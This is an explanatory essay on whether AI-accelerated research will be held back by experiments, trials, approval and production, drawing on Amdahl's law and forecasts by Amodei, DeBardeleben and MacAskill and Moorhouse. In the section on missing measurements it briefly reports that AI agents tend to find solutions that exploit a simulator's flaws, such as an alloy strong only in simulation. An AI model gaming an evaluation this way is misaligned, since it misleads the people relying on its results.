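# Will AI-accelerated research outrun the physical steps of development?

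## The stages of research and development, and how one of them can set the pace

Research and development turns an idea into something people use, such as a drug, a car battery or a factory machine. Some of the work is reading, reasoning, designing and coding, and AI systems now do a large and growing share of that. The rest happens in laboratories, clinics, test sites and factories, where people or robots handle materials and then often have to wait. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the product might arrive ten times sooner, or it might arrive at nearly the same date as before because the clinic and the factory still run at their old speed.

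Forecasters of AI care about this because their largest predictions depend on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They start from the growth of cognitive labour. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. But cognitive labour alone does not produce vaccines or aircraft, and they expect research to speed up greatly in mathematics and computational biology and less in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. If designs piled up and few were built, both the benefits and the dangers of that decade would be very different from those that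 MacAskill and Moorhouse predict.

### From a question to a product in use

A project passes through roughly eight stages. Researchers pick a question, form a hypothesis and design an experiment or a product. They then make what the design requires, such as a compound or a prototype, and test it. If it passes, a regulator or a customer has to approve it, a manufacturer has to produce it in quantity, and people have to adopt it.

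The question, the hypothesis and the design are cognitive work, meaning tasks that a person or an AI system can do at a computer. So are simulation and data analysis at any stage. Fabrication, testing on real matter or people, production and adoption are physical steps because they have to happen at least partly outside a computer. Approval falls between the two. An official reading a file does cognitive work, but the file has to contain test results, and the agency has its own timetable.

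Published lists of research tasks stop at much the same point. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides a biomedical project into nine tasks, from reviewing the literature to publishing the paper, and counts only one, carrying out the experiment, as physical. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists eight steps, ending with communicating the findings. That is about where a drug company or an aircraft maker would say the expensive part begins. A share of "thinking time" taken from either list will therefore be too high for a product that still has to win approval and go into production.

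The size of that share depends heavily on what one counts. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led through to publication. The projects took 72 months on average, with nearly three quarters of that time spent on cognitive tasks, though eight people's recollections are weak evidence. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, uses a hypothetical share of 5%. The two figures are closer than they look because Blekhman counts only literature review and hypothesis generation, while the larger figure includes data analysis, writing and the whole publication process.

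Some of the time in the "cognitive" column is also not spent thinking. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, and another in which reviewers spent about six hours on each review. An AI system that reviewed the manuscript in a minute would save about six hours, but saving the rest of the 17 weeks would require journals to change how they work.

Researchers may also have to repeat stages. After a failed test they return to the design, an unexpected result may lead them to revise the hypothesis, and a reviewer can ask for another experiment when they thought the project was finished. The length of a project therefore depends on both how long each round takes and how many rounds the project needs.

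### Amdahl's law

An example from Google DeepMind shows how unevenly AI can speed up the stages of research. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team needed most of a decade to work out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, with the result still unpublished, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's AI agent. Within two days it produced five possible explanations, and the one it ranked first was the hypothesis the team had spent those years working to prove. Having such a tool at the start would have saved the team a good deal of time, but surely less than a decade, because they would still have had to prove the hypothesis.

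The rule for calculating such savings comes from computing. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, argued against computers built from many processors working side by side. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in real workloads were for data housekeeping, which seemed to require running in sequence. Even if that overhead were cut in half, it would limit the whole machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate, however many processors were added. He concluded that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much.

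Engineers later condensed the argument into a formula, now known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / S)

Here f is the fraction of the original time that the improved part took, and S is how many times faster that part has become. As S grows, f / S shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1 / (1 − f). Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies this ceiling to whole fields. If AI can address 90% of what slows down pure mathematics, the ceiling is 10 times. If it can address 30% of what slows down commercial aviation, the ceiling is about 1.4 times, even with perfect AI. The percentages are Duraisamy's guesses, and the ceilings depend entirely on them.

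Suppose a new product takes two years to design, one to make, five to test and one to get approved. If the stages don't overlap, development takes nine years.

| Invented project (years) | Design | Making | Testing | Approval | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 9 | – |
| Instant design | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 1.29 times |
| Testing time halved | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 6.5 | 1.38 times |

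If AI made design instantaneous, the most it could do for that stage, the product would arrive two years sooner. Halving the testing time would save more. Testing is therefore the project's rate-limiting step, the stage where a speedup would shorten the whole process most. It is also a bottleneck, because it limits how much time improvements to the other stages can save. Even if design, making and approval took no time, the product would still be five years away.

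The rate-limiting step need not be the longest one. Suppose that four and a half of the five testing years consist of watching whether a material corrodes, and that nobody knows how to hurry corrosion. Then testing has only half a year to give, design has two, and a project manager should put the money into design. (How anyone finds the limiting step in a real project, where the stages overlap and nobody has a neat table, is a harder matter and comes later.)

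Speeding up one stage also increases the share of total time that the others take. Hebenstreit and colleagues consider a hypothetical 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for biological processes that can't be sped up, such as cell growth or tumour progression. If only the cognitive work becomes 100 times faster, the project takes about 12 months, a third of the original time. If the compressible laboratory work also becomes 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, and the three months of waiting rise from 8% of the total to 83%. The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper range of published reports, often on narrow tasks in favourable conditions, and seven of the eight researchers whom the team consulted thought the laboratory factor was too high. Even with different factors, though, the work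 that can't be shortened eventually takes up most of the project's time as the rest gets faster.

### Two ways out of the arithmetic

Amdahl's law treats the length of every other stage as fixed. That was reasonable for a computer program, where faster arithmetic doesn't change the amount of housekeeping. It often isn't reasonable for research, because design affects how much testing is needed.

Suppose the invented project's six years of making and testing covered two candidates. The first took half a year to make and failed after two years of tests. The second took half a year to make and passed after three. If better design had picked the second candidate at the outset, the project would have needed fewer tests and saved two and a half years, even with each test running at the same speed. With instant design as well, the project would take four and a half years instead of nine, a gain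 of 2 times, compared with 1.29 times from instant design alone.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that AI could produce cell models, animal models or simulations that predict results in people more accurately, so that clinical trials would need less repetition. He still expects some repetition, because some things cannot be deduced and take a minimum number of tries to learn.

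Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, a reply to remarks Amodei made in an interview, puts the failure rate of drugs entering clinical trials at about 90%, so there is a lot of wasted testing to avoid. But the reply also distinguishes a trial's chance of success from its speed. Although a better drug is more likely to pass, doctors still have to recruit patients and follow them over time. In the invented project, likewise, the good candidate spends three years in testing no matter how early someone picks it.

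The remaining option is to shorten the physical steps themselves. Robots can work through the night, a quicker test may give the same answer as a slow one, and a regulator can change its timetable. Hebenstreit and colleagues report a robotic chemistry system that made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours, compared with 120 hours by manual methods. AI may help with this too, by running the robots or inventing the quicker test, and then the fraction f in Amdahl's formula is larger than a count of desk work would suggest. Some durations, however, are set by the question being asked. One researcher in the Vienna team's survey gave the example of an experiment that has to take three months because it measures an effect three months after an intervention.

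### Latency and throughput

Everything so far concerns latency, the time one project takes from start to finish. Throughput, the number of projects that finish each year, can rise a great deal while latency stays the same. If a company runs ten copies of the nine-year project side by side, each with a different product, it will finish ten products instead of one, but the first will still arrive in year nine.

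Reports of "acceleration" often mix the two. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry workflow that handled 16 samples in parallel and ran 688 experiments in eight days. A chemist working by hand would need about half a day for each experiment, so the workflow counts as roughly 40 times faster. But if its 43 batches ran one after another around the clock, each took about four and a half hours, which is not far from a chemist's half day. Nearly all of the gain came from running many experiments at once and working day and night. The fortyfold figure is right for a team screening hundreds of independent compounds, but very little has changed for a team whose next experiment depends on the result of the last.

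This is why it matters how much of research consists of chains, in which each discovery needs the one before it, and how much consists of separate problems that people can work on at the same time. Amodei thinks many of the most important discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent of one another, so massive parallel effort could make up for slow experiments. But he also gives serial dependence, along with the time experiments take, as a reason to doubt that a century of biology could fit into a single year.

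Parallel work also needs more laboratory benches, trial sites and trained staff. When ideas arrive faster than laboratories can test them, they queue, and the wait lengthens each project even if the test itself takes no longer. There are already signs of this. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, so the percentages could overstate how common this is. A longer backlog also matters little if most of the extra hypotheses are poor ones.

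### Three views

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what it implies. Duraisamy, Blekhman and DeBardeleben argue that the physical steps will hold progress back. DeBardeleben grants that AI will make evidence much easier to analyze, but notes that no model has access to a measurement nobody has made. Amodei, by contrast, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, even though experiments will stay fairly slow.

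The boldest view is that better thinking can get around slow experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend it in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with an example that follows Amdahl's law, a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, but one hour of that is spent in the shop, so even faster travel would save little more. They then argue that research differs from the shopping trip because a clever enough reasoner can often extract the answer from old data or find a faster test.

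Much of the dispute is about complementarity, the economists' term for how far research needs both thinking and experiments, so that more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. The rest is about how many rounds of testing a drug or an alloy really needs, and how many happen only because the design was poor. It is also about how much of a physical step that takes, say, five years is due to chemistry or biology, and how much is due to queues, money and rules that people could change.

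## The view that physical steps will hold progress back

In October 2026, DeBardeleben asked what would still limit science if AI became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task a computer can do. He set aside whether or when this will happen. He argued that hypotheses and analyses would become cheap compared with the experiments needed to test them, a change he calls the scarcity inversion.

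### Four things that stay scarce

DeBardeleben expects selection, physical access, validation and institutional choice to remain scarce. Selection means deciding which questions and proposals deserve further work. A system that can produce millions of plausible hypotheses must divide limited computing time among them, and a laboratory must then choose the few proposals it will test. Mistakes in the laboratory's choice are more serious because lost instrument time can't be recovered. AI can do some of the ranking, but DeBardeleben cites a test of automated hypothesis ranking in which even the better method was far from reliable. He also warns that every proposal on a list may look sensible while all of them rest on the same false assumption, and that several AI models may agree only because they learned the same error. He would therefore reserve some laboratory time for experiments that could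 prove the whole programme wrong.

Physical access means contact with the world, such as beam time at an accelerator, a slot on a telescope or a laboratory able to make the sample. It also includes the work around a measurement, from preparing the specimen to passing a safety review. Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses, runs and analyses experiments in a loop, help most where researchers can standardise samples and procedures. They help less with field campaigns and large facilities. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist whom Hall interviewed, says that researchers can so far automate little beyond some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

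Validation establishes which claims the evidence supports, and how firmly. A model can give a detailed answer in seconds when the measurements behind it would take weeks, and even a correct answer may be useless if nobody can trace it back to the samples and the instrument's calibration. Institutional choice comes next, when someone with authority has to decide whether the result justifies spending money or taking a risk, and has to answer for the decision. DeBardeleben's reason is that institutions can hold people to account because misusing authority has consequences for their future, and he thinks present AI agents have no comparable stake. His argument doesn't depend on AI being bad at assessing risk.

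He illustrates this with an imaginary search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulations cut them to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, and only two of those fit the instrument schedule. Researchers must connect the measurements to calibration records and processing history before they can call either material a success.

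Even if the agents proposed a hundred thousand compositions, the instruments would still measure only two. But better simulations could put the right material among those two, and the search would succeed at the first attempt. The cut from six to two comes from a schedule, which a second instrument would relax.

Reports from working scientists are consistent with DeBardeleben's view, though the evidence is soft. *Beyond the Desk* (2026), based on interviews and design sessions at 12 scientific workplaces, finds that scientists use AI mostly for desk work. Participants thought their experiments were too high-stakes to risk an AI error. Their workspaces were also awkward for using AI, and it lacked the practical know-how that people pick up by handling equipment. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* reports a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders by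 the Pistoia Alliance, a life-science industry group. In the survey, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and 1% saw it doing so in the wet lab.

Gamble (2026) reports in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that 44% of surveyed scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, but only about a quarter of them placed it in physical experiments or data collection. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was closer to a third. Checking AI output is probably the bottleneck for some of the rest, since nearly half of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time on it.

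### The measurement nobody has made

DeBardeleben himself raises the objection that capable AI should make selection and validation easier too, since both involve reasoning. He accepts this except where a task needs a measurement that nobody has made or the authority of an institution, which reasoning can't supply.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), argues that AI cannot rely on existing measurements alone. Old data record what happened under past conditions, and without further assumptions they establish correlations rather than causes. Hospital records might show that patients on a certain drug lived longer, for example, but perhaps only because doctors gave it to healthier patients. Researchers can intervene in a simulation and watch the result, but simulations are often crude approximations, and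 AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that exploit a simulation's flaws. An agent searching for a strong alloy may find one that is strong only in the simulator. Tomašev and colleagues would still run experiments, after using old data and simulations to discard bad ideas.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains that in mathematics a computer can check a candidate solution at negligible cost, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work. In biomedicine, by contrast, each test is slow and expensive, and its result is only partly informative.

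DeBardeleben's answer is true, but a missing measurement delays research only if nobody can predict the result well enough to do without it. The best-known case of such prediction is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. *Introductory Notes* (2026), an essay in the journal *Dædalus*, reports that AlphaFold reached experimental accuracy and that its team released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Hardly any of those had been measured in a laboratory. Researchers are now also building models of whole cells, which, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), are meant to predict how cells respond to drugs without wet-lab experiments.

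AlphaFold had an unusual advantage, however, because biologists had already collected many well-curated protein structures for it to learn from. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 forecast by Epoch AI, quotes a National Academies report that describes structures and genetic sequences as exceptions in a field where good training data are scarce. *AI in 2030* also notes that predictions of which small molecules bind to a protein struggled to beat chance on a realistic 2024 test. The measurement argument is therefore weak for problems that past experiments have covered thoroughly, but strong for the rest. Even where prediction works, researchers need measurements to check how reliable it is.

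### A forecast for 2030

In a forecast for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, extended the trends in computing power and test scores to 2030 and considered what the resulting systems could do for research. It concluded that the physical parts of scientific research and development would probably have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts. In software and mathematics, a model can train on realistic tasks entirely inside a computer. In medicine, a new drug typically spends eight years in trials and approval, so most drugs approved in 2030 would already have been in trials when Epoch AI was writing.

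The forecast's prediction about digital research has come true early. Epoch AI thought it plausible that AI would prove substantive theorems on its own before 2030, and by October 2026 OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts from a single model. But the forecast only compares the pace of digital research with that of physical research, which could double its pace and still fall far behind mathematics.

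Epoch AI is fairly hopeful about the physical side of biology. It expects investigating a drug target to take fewer hours in the laboratory, and it cites a study that found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a new kind of target and the first clinical trials. If AI can shorten that early period, it could save more years than faster trials would. Epoch AI also says that, if its predictions are right, there will be stronger incentives and more money to overcome physical bottlenecks, but its forecast leaves out the effect of those efforts. This is a large omission if the forecast is used as evidence of a lasting limit.

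### Delays that institutions set

In academic biomedicine, Blekhman blames institutions for much of the delay. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, if it is awarded at all. Ethics approval for studies on people or animals, biosafety approval for work on pathogens, and legal agreements between universities to share data or samples can each take many months. Hiring is slow, and visas make it slower for researchers from abroad. Once a paper is submitted, the journal may need months to find reviewers, and revisions can take years. Blekhman says AI currently improves almost none of this.

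The list describes the delays convincingly, but it doesn't show how much time a project would save without them, because many overlap. A research group waiting to hear about one grant is often running experiments on the last one, and the ethics committee can read the protocol while the laboratory is still hiring. Funding delays matter most for a new group or a new line of work, which can't start until the money arrives.

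AI may also make some of the queues longer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes scientists using AI to write ever more grant applications and papers, so that good prose no longer helps reviewers tell strong proposals from weak ones. Britain's Medical Research Council has gone back to interviewing shortlisted applicants. Some see this as a remedy, but it may also raise costs.

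Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced a laboratory able to go from AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. By Blekhman's count only one of the platform's six parts is AI. To reach that speed the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this to show that the gain came from reorganising the laboratory and not from AI. That seems right, but it is an awkward example for anyone who thinks the physical steps are fixed, because the company removed most of the waiting with money and planning. (It can't have sped up the mice, so its one-day tests will miss any effect that takes longer to appear.)

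Blekhman wants funders to decide within four weeks of submission and journals to publish within two weeks, and expects large gains from AI once institutions have changed. This is a much milder position than the claim that physical and biological limits will hold science back permanently.

### Whether research is where the value lies

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, makes the separate argument that automating ordinary work would be worth much more than automating research. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology able to automate all research, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. If they are right, the pace of laboratory work matters less to the economy than most forecasts suggest.

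Erdil and Barnett base their case on growth accounting, which divides past growth among its sources. Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Roughly half of that came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment and buildings per worker. Another 0.8 points came from total factor productivity, the growth left over after accounting for extra labour and capital. In official figures, private research accounts for 0.2 of those 0.8 points. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates that government research accounts for a quarter of total factor productivity growth, and Erdil and Barnett use this estimate to add another 0.2 points. On this accounting, research explains 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20%.

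Spending follows a similar pattern, with about $5 trillion a year going into capital and $1 trillion into private research. Erdil and Barnett also estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of 1% more research. They calculate that even if research caused all total factor productivity growth, its effect would be only half that of labour.

Two of these inputs need correcting, one upward and one downward. The Bureau of Labor Statistics explains that its figure for private research covers only the benefits that spill over to other firms. Its tables list the direct benefits to the firm that paid for the research separately, at roughly another 0.1 points. Fieldhouse and Mertens have lowered their estimate for government research from a quarter to a fifth. With both changes, research explains about 0.46 points, or 24%, so the conclusion still holds.

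A deeper problem is that growth accounting records what firms bought but not why. When a company replaces its machines with better ones, growth accounting can attribute much of the gain to capital, even though someone had to invent those machines. Erdil and Barnett agree that new technology is essential to long-run growth, but they credit much of it to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

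Erdil and Barnett also doubt that research will be among the first jobs AI takes over. They judged that six of the 14 tasks in an official job description for medical scientists need only abstract reasoning, including just one of the five most important. Some of the other tasks, such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, require manual work. Others, such as planning and directing studies, mainly require the ability to manage a long project. AI agents have improved at that since Erdil and Barnett wrote, so the part of their argument based on manual work now holds up better.

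Critics reply that AI research itself may be automated early, because its staff are expensive, failed attempts are tolerable and few regulations restrict it. They add that progress in chips or weapons could shift power between countries even if it barely moved national income, and that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than its contribution to output. Erdil and Barnett answer the point about AI research: they expect it to run short of computing power for experiments, which would make progress depend again on the physical work of making chips. The point about cancer seems to me harder to answer. It also limits the use of the growth figures here, since they indicate where income is likely to come from but not how soon a particular drug could reach patients.

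### Laws of nature, budgets and rules

DeBardeleben's reply about measurements no one has made implies that his list should be shorter. If AI can do the reasoning in selection and validation, new evidence and the authority to decide are the main things still scarce in those steps. That reduces the list to physical access and institutional choice, and people could change a good part of both.

Some limits on physical access come from nature. Google DeepMind notes that automation can't speed up the growth of a cell line or a chemical reaction, and that some observations can't be made again once missed. But money could ease most of the shortages that DeBardeleben lists by buying more instruments, technicians and laboratory space, and governments have begun to spend it. The US National Science Foundation, for example, has put $100 million towards a network of automated laboratories. Tomašev and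 colleagues say only that the cost of testing will probably be hard to reduce without major investment. They give human genome sequencing as a case where the cost fell by several orders of magnitude, and drug development as one where it kept rising. Even with funding, the largest facilities, such as particle accelerators, take years to build.

Grant cycles, ethics review and the requirement that a named person sign off on a decision are rules that a government or university could change without any new science. Some of them exist because mistakes injure people, though, and a faster committee would have to catch the same mistakes. The sign-off requirement is the hardest to judge. An institution could change its rules to let an AI system approve an experiment, but DeBardeleben's question of who answers for the harm would remain.

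Neither DeBardeleben nor Blekhman measures how much of a real project's time is due to natural limits rather than budgets and rules. In the hypothetical 36-month project from Hebenstreit and colleagues, natural limits accounted for three months. If that share is typical, the physical steps would hold progress back only until institutions changed the budgets and rules that slow them. In a study that has to follow patients for five years, the physical steps would hold progress back no matter how much anyone spent.

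## The view that AI will compress decades of progress into years despite slow experiments

Some forecasters accept that experiments are slow and still expect an enormous speed-up. Amodei expects one in biology, and his case depends on a small number of discoveries mattering more than all the others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect one in technology as a whole, partly because they think fast fields will make up for slow ones.

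### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much being smarter would help with a task, and how soon. His example is an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, hiring another pilot adds little. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Each copy works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can direct experiments through robots or human staff. His period of 5 to 10 years begins only when such a system exists.

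Amodei lists five things that would limit even this system. The first is the speed of the outside world. Experiments on cells, animals and hardware take time and often have to be done in sequence, so a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum length. The second is the need for data. Particle physicists already have more theories than accelerator data can distinguish between, and superintelligent physicists might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The third is intrinsic complexity. Small errors in a chaotic system compound, so even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly. The fourth is human constraints, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both worked. The fifth is physical law, which sets, for example, a minimum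 energy for erasing a bit of information.

DeBardeleben would agree with most of this list. Amodei differs in expecting many of the limits to loosen with time. AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes live animals, or help a country set up simpler rules for trials. Only physical laws are absolute. He also expects AI to build better AI, but in a footnote Amodei predicts that this will matter less than people imagine, because the other limits will remain. (Commenters on the forum LessWrong replied that he underrates what much smarter systems could do.)

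### The step that carries the biology estimate

Amodei has in mind an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including inventing new ways to measure things. This is his reply to biologists, who often object that AI can analyse data but can't produce better data. He estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. He thinks nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from such discoveries. He claims that a lot more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. At ten times the rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years.

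His argument depends mostly on the claim about talent, and he gives three reasons for it. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than a long random search. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. And the successful projects were often small, with few people expecting much from them, so money can't have been the main factor.

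These reasons are suggestive but weak, since they come from looking back at successes. Someone who makes one great discovery attracts funding, students and equipment, which also help with the next. Some of CRISPR's 25 years may have been spent on experiments that had to come first, and Amodei doesn't try to separate that time from the years when nobody had the idea. His remark about mRNA vaccines even counts slightly against him, because he cites their inventor as someone whose work the scientific community failed to support. In that case the talent was already there but the backing was missing, and a cleverer researcher would have faced the same funders.

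The estimate also depends on the rest of biology speeding up at a similar rate. Suppose the major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and arrive ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace. If the two halves simply add together, biology moves 5.5 times as fast. If every advance requires developing a new tool and then spending equally long applying it, Amdahl's law gives only 1.8 times. Amodei reaches a factor of ten because he assumes the applications, which require experiments, will follow from the tools at a similar pace.

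In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply for Asimov Press, McCarty questions whether the tools themselves could come so quickly. They depend on understanding cells, and biologists lack the data to do that. Nobody can tell without an experiment whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a particular plant gene, and hundreds of *E. coli*'s own genes have unknown functions. McCarty thinks the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine task, takes up to a week.

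McCarty's remedies, however, are mostly inventions. He suggests cheaper ways of making DNA, for instance, and replacing *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4. Amodei thinks intelligence helps most with this kind of discovery. They disagree mainly about the order, because McCarty wants faster experiments and better measurements first, partly so that researchers can train better AI on the results. But it would be rash to assume that the tools will keep improving. By McCarty's figures, the price per letter of making DNA fell about 200-fold from 2000, but it has been flat or rising since 2020.

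### Why ten times and not a hundred

Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of biology in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. These positions are consistent because the limit he has in mind is latency, the time each experiment takes. Several rounds of experiments fit into a decade but not into a year, and many projects could run in parallel during that decade.

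Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a very large study. The average cancer drug, for example, extends life by a few months. He thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for trials of a treatment that works very well, and he notes that regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

A year is not enough for everything on Amodei's list of predictions, which includes doubling the human lifespan to about 150. In a footnote, he concedes that AI might achieve this within the 5 to 10 years without anyone knowing yet. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* makes a similar point about disease, which can take a lifetime to develop. Amodei hopes for biomarkers, measurements in the body that would show early whether a treatment slows ageing, but researchers would still have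 to show that a biomarker predicts how long people live.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), expects slower progress than Amodei does because he thinks human imperfections, institutions and laws are stronger constraints. On medicine, Amodei responds that successful drugs generally reach patients. That addresses adoption but not approval, which may involve waiting even in an emergency. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because they must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

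Amodei's later statements address when powerful AI will arrive and don't revise his tenfold estimate. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeated his definition of powerful AI, including the caveat that the physical world's response time may limit it. He wrote that it could be one to two years away and that AI was already speeding up AI development at Anthropic. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he again put powerful AI a few years off.

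### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that AI research effort is growing 600 times faster than human research effort. The computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5 times a year, and the computing needed to run a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together these let the number of AI "researchers" grow about 25-fold a year. That is an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the growth rate of about 4% for human researchers. The ratio doesn't measure how much research AI does now, so it matters only once AI does a sizeable share.

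They expect AI to match the combined research effort of all human scientists within two decades, and possibly much sooner. The paper's PDF edition calls parity with the best human researchers fairly likely within the coming years, whereas the web edition gives a "decade or two" and adds a warning that extra computing power may be starting to yield smaller improvements. As evidence of how fast AI was improving in early 2025, both editions cite a measurement showing that the length of tasks it could complete doubled roughly every seven months.

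They set out two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, AI companies can no longer build bigger training runs and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the aggressive one, it grows 25-fold each year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

More effort does not bring equally more progress, and they allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". People also tend to find the easy ideas first, which is known as "fishing out". Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about 20-fold, while technology advanced at roughly the same rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into a standard formula from growth economics:

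growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, captures duplication, and β, set at 2.4, captures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Because of duplication, making technology advance ten times as fast takes more than ten times the effort. It takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times as much.
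2. As ideas get harder to find, effort must keep growing to hold that pace. In the formula, steady growth in technology equals λ/β times the growth in effort, so today's 4% growth in researchers gives 1.25% a year. Ten times that, 12.5%, needs effort to grow by 40% a year, which is about 29-fold over a decade.
3. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives roughly 620.

This assumes the 21.5-fold jump happens all at once. If growth is gradual, effort has to double every year, or increase about a thousandfold over the decade. In the conservative scenario, effort increases ten-million-fold, which in the model is enough for more than 300 years of progress.

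The formula models research as thinking alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that laboratory work, equipment and experiments that must run one after another would increasingly hold progress back. To allow for this, they raise the required increase in effort another tenfold, to 10,000 times. Their lower estimate of growth in AI effort, ten million times, is still a thousand times larger than that. (This estimate comes from the paper's table. A later passage gives ten billion, but the argument needs only the smaller number.) They conclude that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not.

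### Which fields count towards the average

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some fields to advance faster than others, but they argue that the slowest field doesn't set the overall pace. They write that the world could still see a century of development in a decade with no progress at all in medicine or particle physics, if other fields moved fast enough.

This arithmetic is right, but its result depends on how much weight the slow fields get. Suppose those fields move at twice today's pace.

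| Weight of the slow fields | Speed-up the other fields need for a tenfold average |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12 times |
| 50% | 18 times |
| 80% | 42 times |

Slow fields might get little weight in a measure of progress that counts published ideas, but they would get a lot in one that counts new medicines, vehicles and power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse define progress very broadly, including scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances, but the baseline in their calculation is 1.25% annual growth in total factor productivity. At that rate, a century of progress makes the economy about 3.5 times as productive. A century's worth of theorems could arrive in a decade without raising productivity that much, unless people used them to make or run things better. The argument that fast fields can keep the average high therefore works better for the broad definition of progress than for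 the productivity growth used in the calculation.

The average also doesn't support Amodei's forecast. His tenfold estimate is for biology and medicine, and drug development is one of the areas where MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a smaller gain. They could be right about technology overall even if he is wrong about medicine.

### How far thinking can stand in for experiments

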